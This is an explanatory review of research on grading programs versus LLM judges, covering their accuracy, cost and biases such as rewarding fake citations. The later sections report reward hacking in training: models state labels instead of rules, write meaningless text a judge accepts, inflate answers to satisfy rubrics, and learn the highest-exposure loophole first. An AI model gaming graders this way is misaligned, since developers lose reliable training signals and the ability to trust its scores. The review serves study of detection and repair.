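| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 81.9% | 79.9% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

On two of the datasets, a judge was marked correct if it agreed with GPT-4, so some of the model judges' lead may come from favoring the same kinds of answers as GPT-4. On MultiPref, where a majority of four people determined the correct choice, the programs were close behind and beat GPT-5, which scored 68.4%. But they were about 10 points behind on PandaLM, where people also determined the correct choice.

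When the programs passed uncertain pairs to a model judge, the combination was more accurate than weak judges alone but less accurate than strong ones. Passing about a third of the pairs to OLMo-2-7B gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for that model alone. Passing 42% to Qwen2.5-14B gave 84.8%, compared with 87.7% when that model judged every pair.

The programs cost far less than direct judgment. In 2025, GPT-4o wrote 52 of them for about five cents. Having GPT-4o judge every comparison itself would have cost an estimated $133 to $300 per dataset. The 80 programs from 2026 cost about $7 per dataset, compared with about $300 to $360 for GPT-4 to judge 20,000 pairs.

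Programs' cheap verdicts are less useful if they train worse models. In 2025, reward models trained on programs' verdicts did worse than those trained on model judges' verdicts in 9 of 11 comparisons. In 2026, the models trained on programs' verdicts scored about four points higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. However, all the scores were between 52% and 62%, and random guessing would score 50%.

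### Bias in the programs

When a program scores each answer separately, the order of the answers doesn't affect their scores. Swapping the answers never changed the newer version's verdict, but it changed Qwen2.5-14B's in 40% of pairs. The 2025 version's verdict stayed the same only 86% of the time, probably because it counted every tie as a vote for the second answer.

For other biases, the researchers took two equally good answers and added something irrelevant to one of them, such as fake references or decorative formatting. In 2025, PAJAMA's verdicts stayed the same 64.2% of the time, averaged over four kinds of bias including position, compared with 48.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala report that the altered answer won 20.3% of the time with PAJAMA and 44.0% with Qwen2.5-14B. (The three separate rates they give for PAJAMA average only 15.3%.)

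The 2026 results are less favorable to PAJAMA. Its verdicts still changed less often than Qwen2.5-14B's (12.1% against 15.6%), but the altered answer now won 39.8% of the time with PAJAMA and 24.6% with Qwen2.5-14B. These win rates are hard to interpret, since a judge that chose randomly between two equally good answers would produce a win rate of 50%.

Fake references caused much of the reversal. Answers with them won 2.8% of the time with the 2025 programs and 47.1% with the 2026 programs. The criteria are a likely reason. The 2025 programs gave no extra credit for citations, while the 2026 criteria included instructions for Claude to treat citations, names and dates as signs of accuracy and to reward headings and bullet points. The researchers had effectively asked for these biases, but anyone can find them by reading the criteria.

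### Rubrics as programs

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used three models to translate rubrics into scoring programs, with and without tools for analyzing text. The best of the nine resulting versions chose the better argument 91% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 judging directly. GPT-5.5 did better than the best version on general helpfulness (79% to 75%) and on medical answers (64% to 53%).

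The programs' 53% is barely better than chance, and picking the best of nine versions after the test inflates their score. One wrong drug or missing warning can make a medical answer dangerous, and such errors are hard to catch by looking for words. The code did make a smaller error easy to spot. One of Claude's medical scoring functions had a stated maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to only 19.

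### A separate program for each search topic

A program may do better if it only has to judge answers to one question. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested this on search results in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* The US standards institute NIST compares search engines by having people grade how relevant each passage is to a query. In the researchers' method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote new programs for each query to do this grading.

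For the query "when was the salvation army founded", a program answers four yes-or-no questions about each passage. Is it about the Salvation Army? Does it contain some answer? Does it contain the exact answer? Is it mainly about this question? A fixed formula outside the program then gives the grade:

- 0 if the passage is off the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but contains no answer
- 3 if it contains the exact answer and is mainly about the question
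- 2 otherwise

For each query, Claude independently writes three programs, and the system averages their grades and rounds down. Claude sees no human grades for the query in one version and 16 graded passages in another. The table shows how well each method agreed with the NIST graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5, grading up to 100 passages at a time.

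| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 graded passages | Sonnet, 16 graded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

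Without graded passages, the programs roughly matched Sonnet on the first four collections and fell short on DL 2023, Robust04 and TREC-COVID. The researchers had developed the method on the first two collections and changed it after the third, so DL 2022 is the fairest test of those four. Even there, the programs did significantly worse than Sonnet did when grading one passage at a time. Robust04 and TREC-COVID have longer documents, and each topic comes with a description of what counts as relevant, which seems harder to capture by matching words.

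With 16 graded passages, the programs beat Sonnet on the first four collections, tied on DL 2023, and stayed about 0.05 behind on the other two. But the researchers chose those passages to cover every grade, which was possible only because people had already graded them. An office could realistically use the top three passages from a simple keyword search instead, but when the researchers tried this, agreement hardly improved.

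When comparing search engines, their order matters more than any single grade. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. On DL 2019 to 2022, the programs' rankings had a tau of 0.87 to 0.91 with the official ones, or 0.93 to 0.94 with 16 graded passages. But for the ten best engines of 2022, tau was only 0.24 without graded passages, so the programs put about 62% of pairs in the right order. The programs can separate good engines from poor ones but are much less useful for choosing among the best.

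Writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per topic. With 16 graded passages, the programs became cheaper than Sonnet at about 350 passages per topic, or 200 for the longer documents. DL 2019 has only about 200 graded passages per topic, so Sonnet would have been cheaper there.

Most of the programs' decisions come from lists of words and phrases. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explains that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. The NIST grader and Sonnet both gave it a 2, but all the programs gave it a 0 because they searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge". On a query about what to call a baby nurse, Sonnet mistakenly gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The programs correctly rejected that passage.

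### How models learn to exploit a program

These errors matter more when developers use a grader's scores to train a model, because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. None of these three projects used its programs in reinforcement learning. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass a program's checks without giving better answers. If developers used the grant program above as a reward, a model could earn four of the five points by putting a number and the word "therefore" in every answer.

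A program that checks only part of a task can reward answers that fail the rest. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gives models labeled examples and asks for a general rule, but the program checks only whether the rule produces the right labels. Trained models can pass by stating each example's label instead of finding a rule. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the program checks only the last step of an answer, so an answer with only that step right gets the same score as a fully correct one. One remedy the paper tests is auditing some answers in full during training.

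Programs that check mathematics sometimes reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer with the correct one. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers, usually because the answer was in a different form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers as models got stronger and problems got harder.

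The researchers then had a small model judge recheck only the answers that the program rejected. Training with this combination raised a model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Next, they trained the judge specifically to check answers, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. But the model in training learned to write meaningless text that the judge accepted, and its best average score was only 55.6%. Accepting a bad answer can do more harm than rejecting a good one, because the model can learn to produce more answers like it.

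### How models learn to exploit a judge

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, can predict which trick a model will learn first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges mark as correct. Before training, they measure how often the model produces each kind and how often the judge accepts it. They then calculate its exposure:

$$E = N\,p\,a$$

- $N$ is the number of answers the model writes in each training step.
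- $p$ is the share of its answers that use the trick.
- $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 4% use one trick and the judge accepts 60% of them, the trick earns about six rewards per step. If only 1% use a second trick and the judge accepts 90%, it earns about two. The model should learn the first trick sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

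Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 training runs. In all 12, the model first learned the trick with the highest exposure, but in only six was that also the trick the judge accepted most often. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward. The researchers had to put the tricks into the model's earlier training data because the small model almost never produced them by itself. The experiment therefore shows which weakness a model is likely to find first, but not how often models exploit judges in normal training.

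Rubrics don't prevent gaming either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a model judge to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. Three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

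The stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, so the model had learned to include more. Bias toward long answers can't explain the preference for the original model, because its answers were shorter.

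A rubric can fail in the same way as a program. If the criteria leave out what is wrong with an answer, even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will reward that answer.

### Finding and repairing the failures

An overseer can't detect gaming from the training score, because it rises whether the model is improving or cheating. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the stronger models' scores had leveled off. On a separate medical test, the trained model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With either kind of grader, someone has to check a sample of answers with a grader that wasn't used in training.

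When an overseer finds an answer that wrongly got a high score, a grading program is easier to repair than a model judge, because the overseer can fix the faulty line. The overseer can test how often a model judge accepts a known trick, but may not anticipate the next trick the graded model uses.

Correcting a program doesn't always make it a better judge, because it's much easier to correct one mistake than all mistakes of the same kind. Huang, Qiu and Sala had a coding agent remove PAJAMA's bonuses for lists and similar formatting. Added formatting then changed 13.7% of verdicts, down from 23.1%, but the formatted answer won slightly more often than before. Agichtein and colleagues had Claude revise its programs after showing it their errors on the 16 graded passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement on other passages hardly changed. Three other attempts at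 correction also failed to help on new passages.

Some model judges are also easy to fix. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for AI agents, reports that an agent in training was confusing the model judge with increasingly complicated text. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this. But when Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked a trick that a model had learned, the model learned a new one only 10 or 20 training steps later.

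Replacing the judge may work better than blocking one trick at a time, provided someone tests the replacement. Of two judges released in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 tricks, each at most 1.5% of the time. The larger Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of the tricks 85% of the time.

An overseer also can't rely on disagreement among programs to show which grades need a second look. PAJAMA's programs tended to disagree on the pairs they were likely to get wrong, so passing those pairs on could help. But in Agichtein and colleagues' tests, the programs disagreed no more on topics they graded badly than on topics they graded well. For example, they all gave the "cold bridging" passage the same wrong grade.
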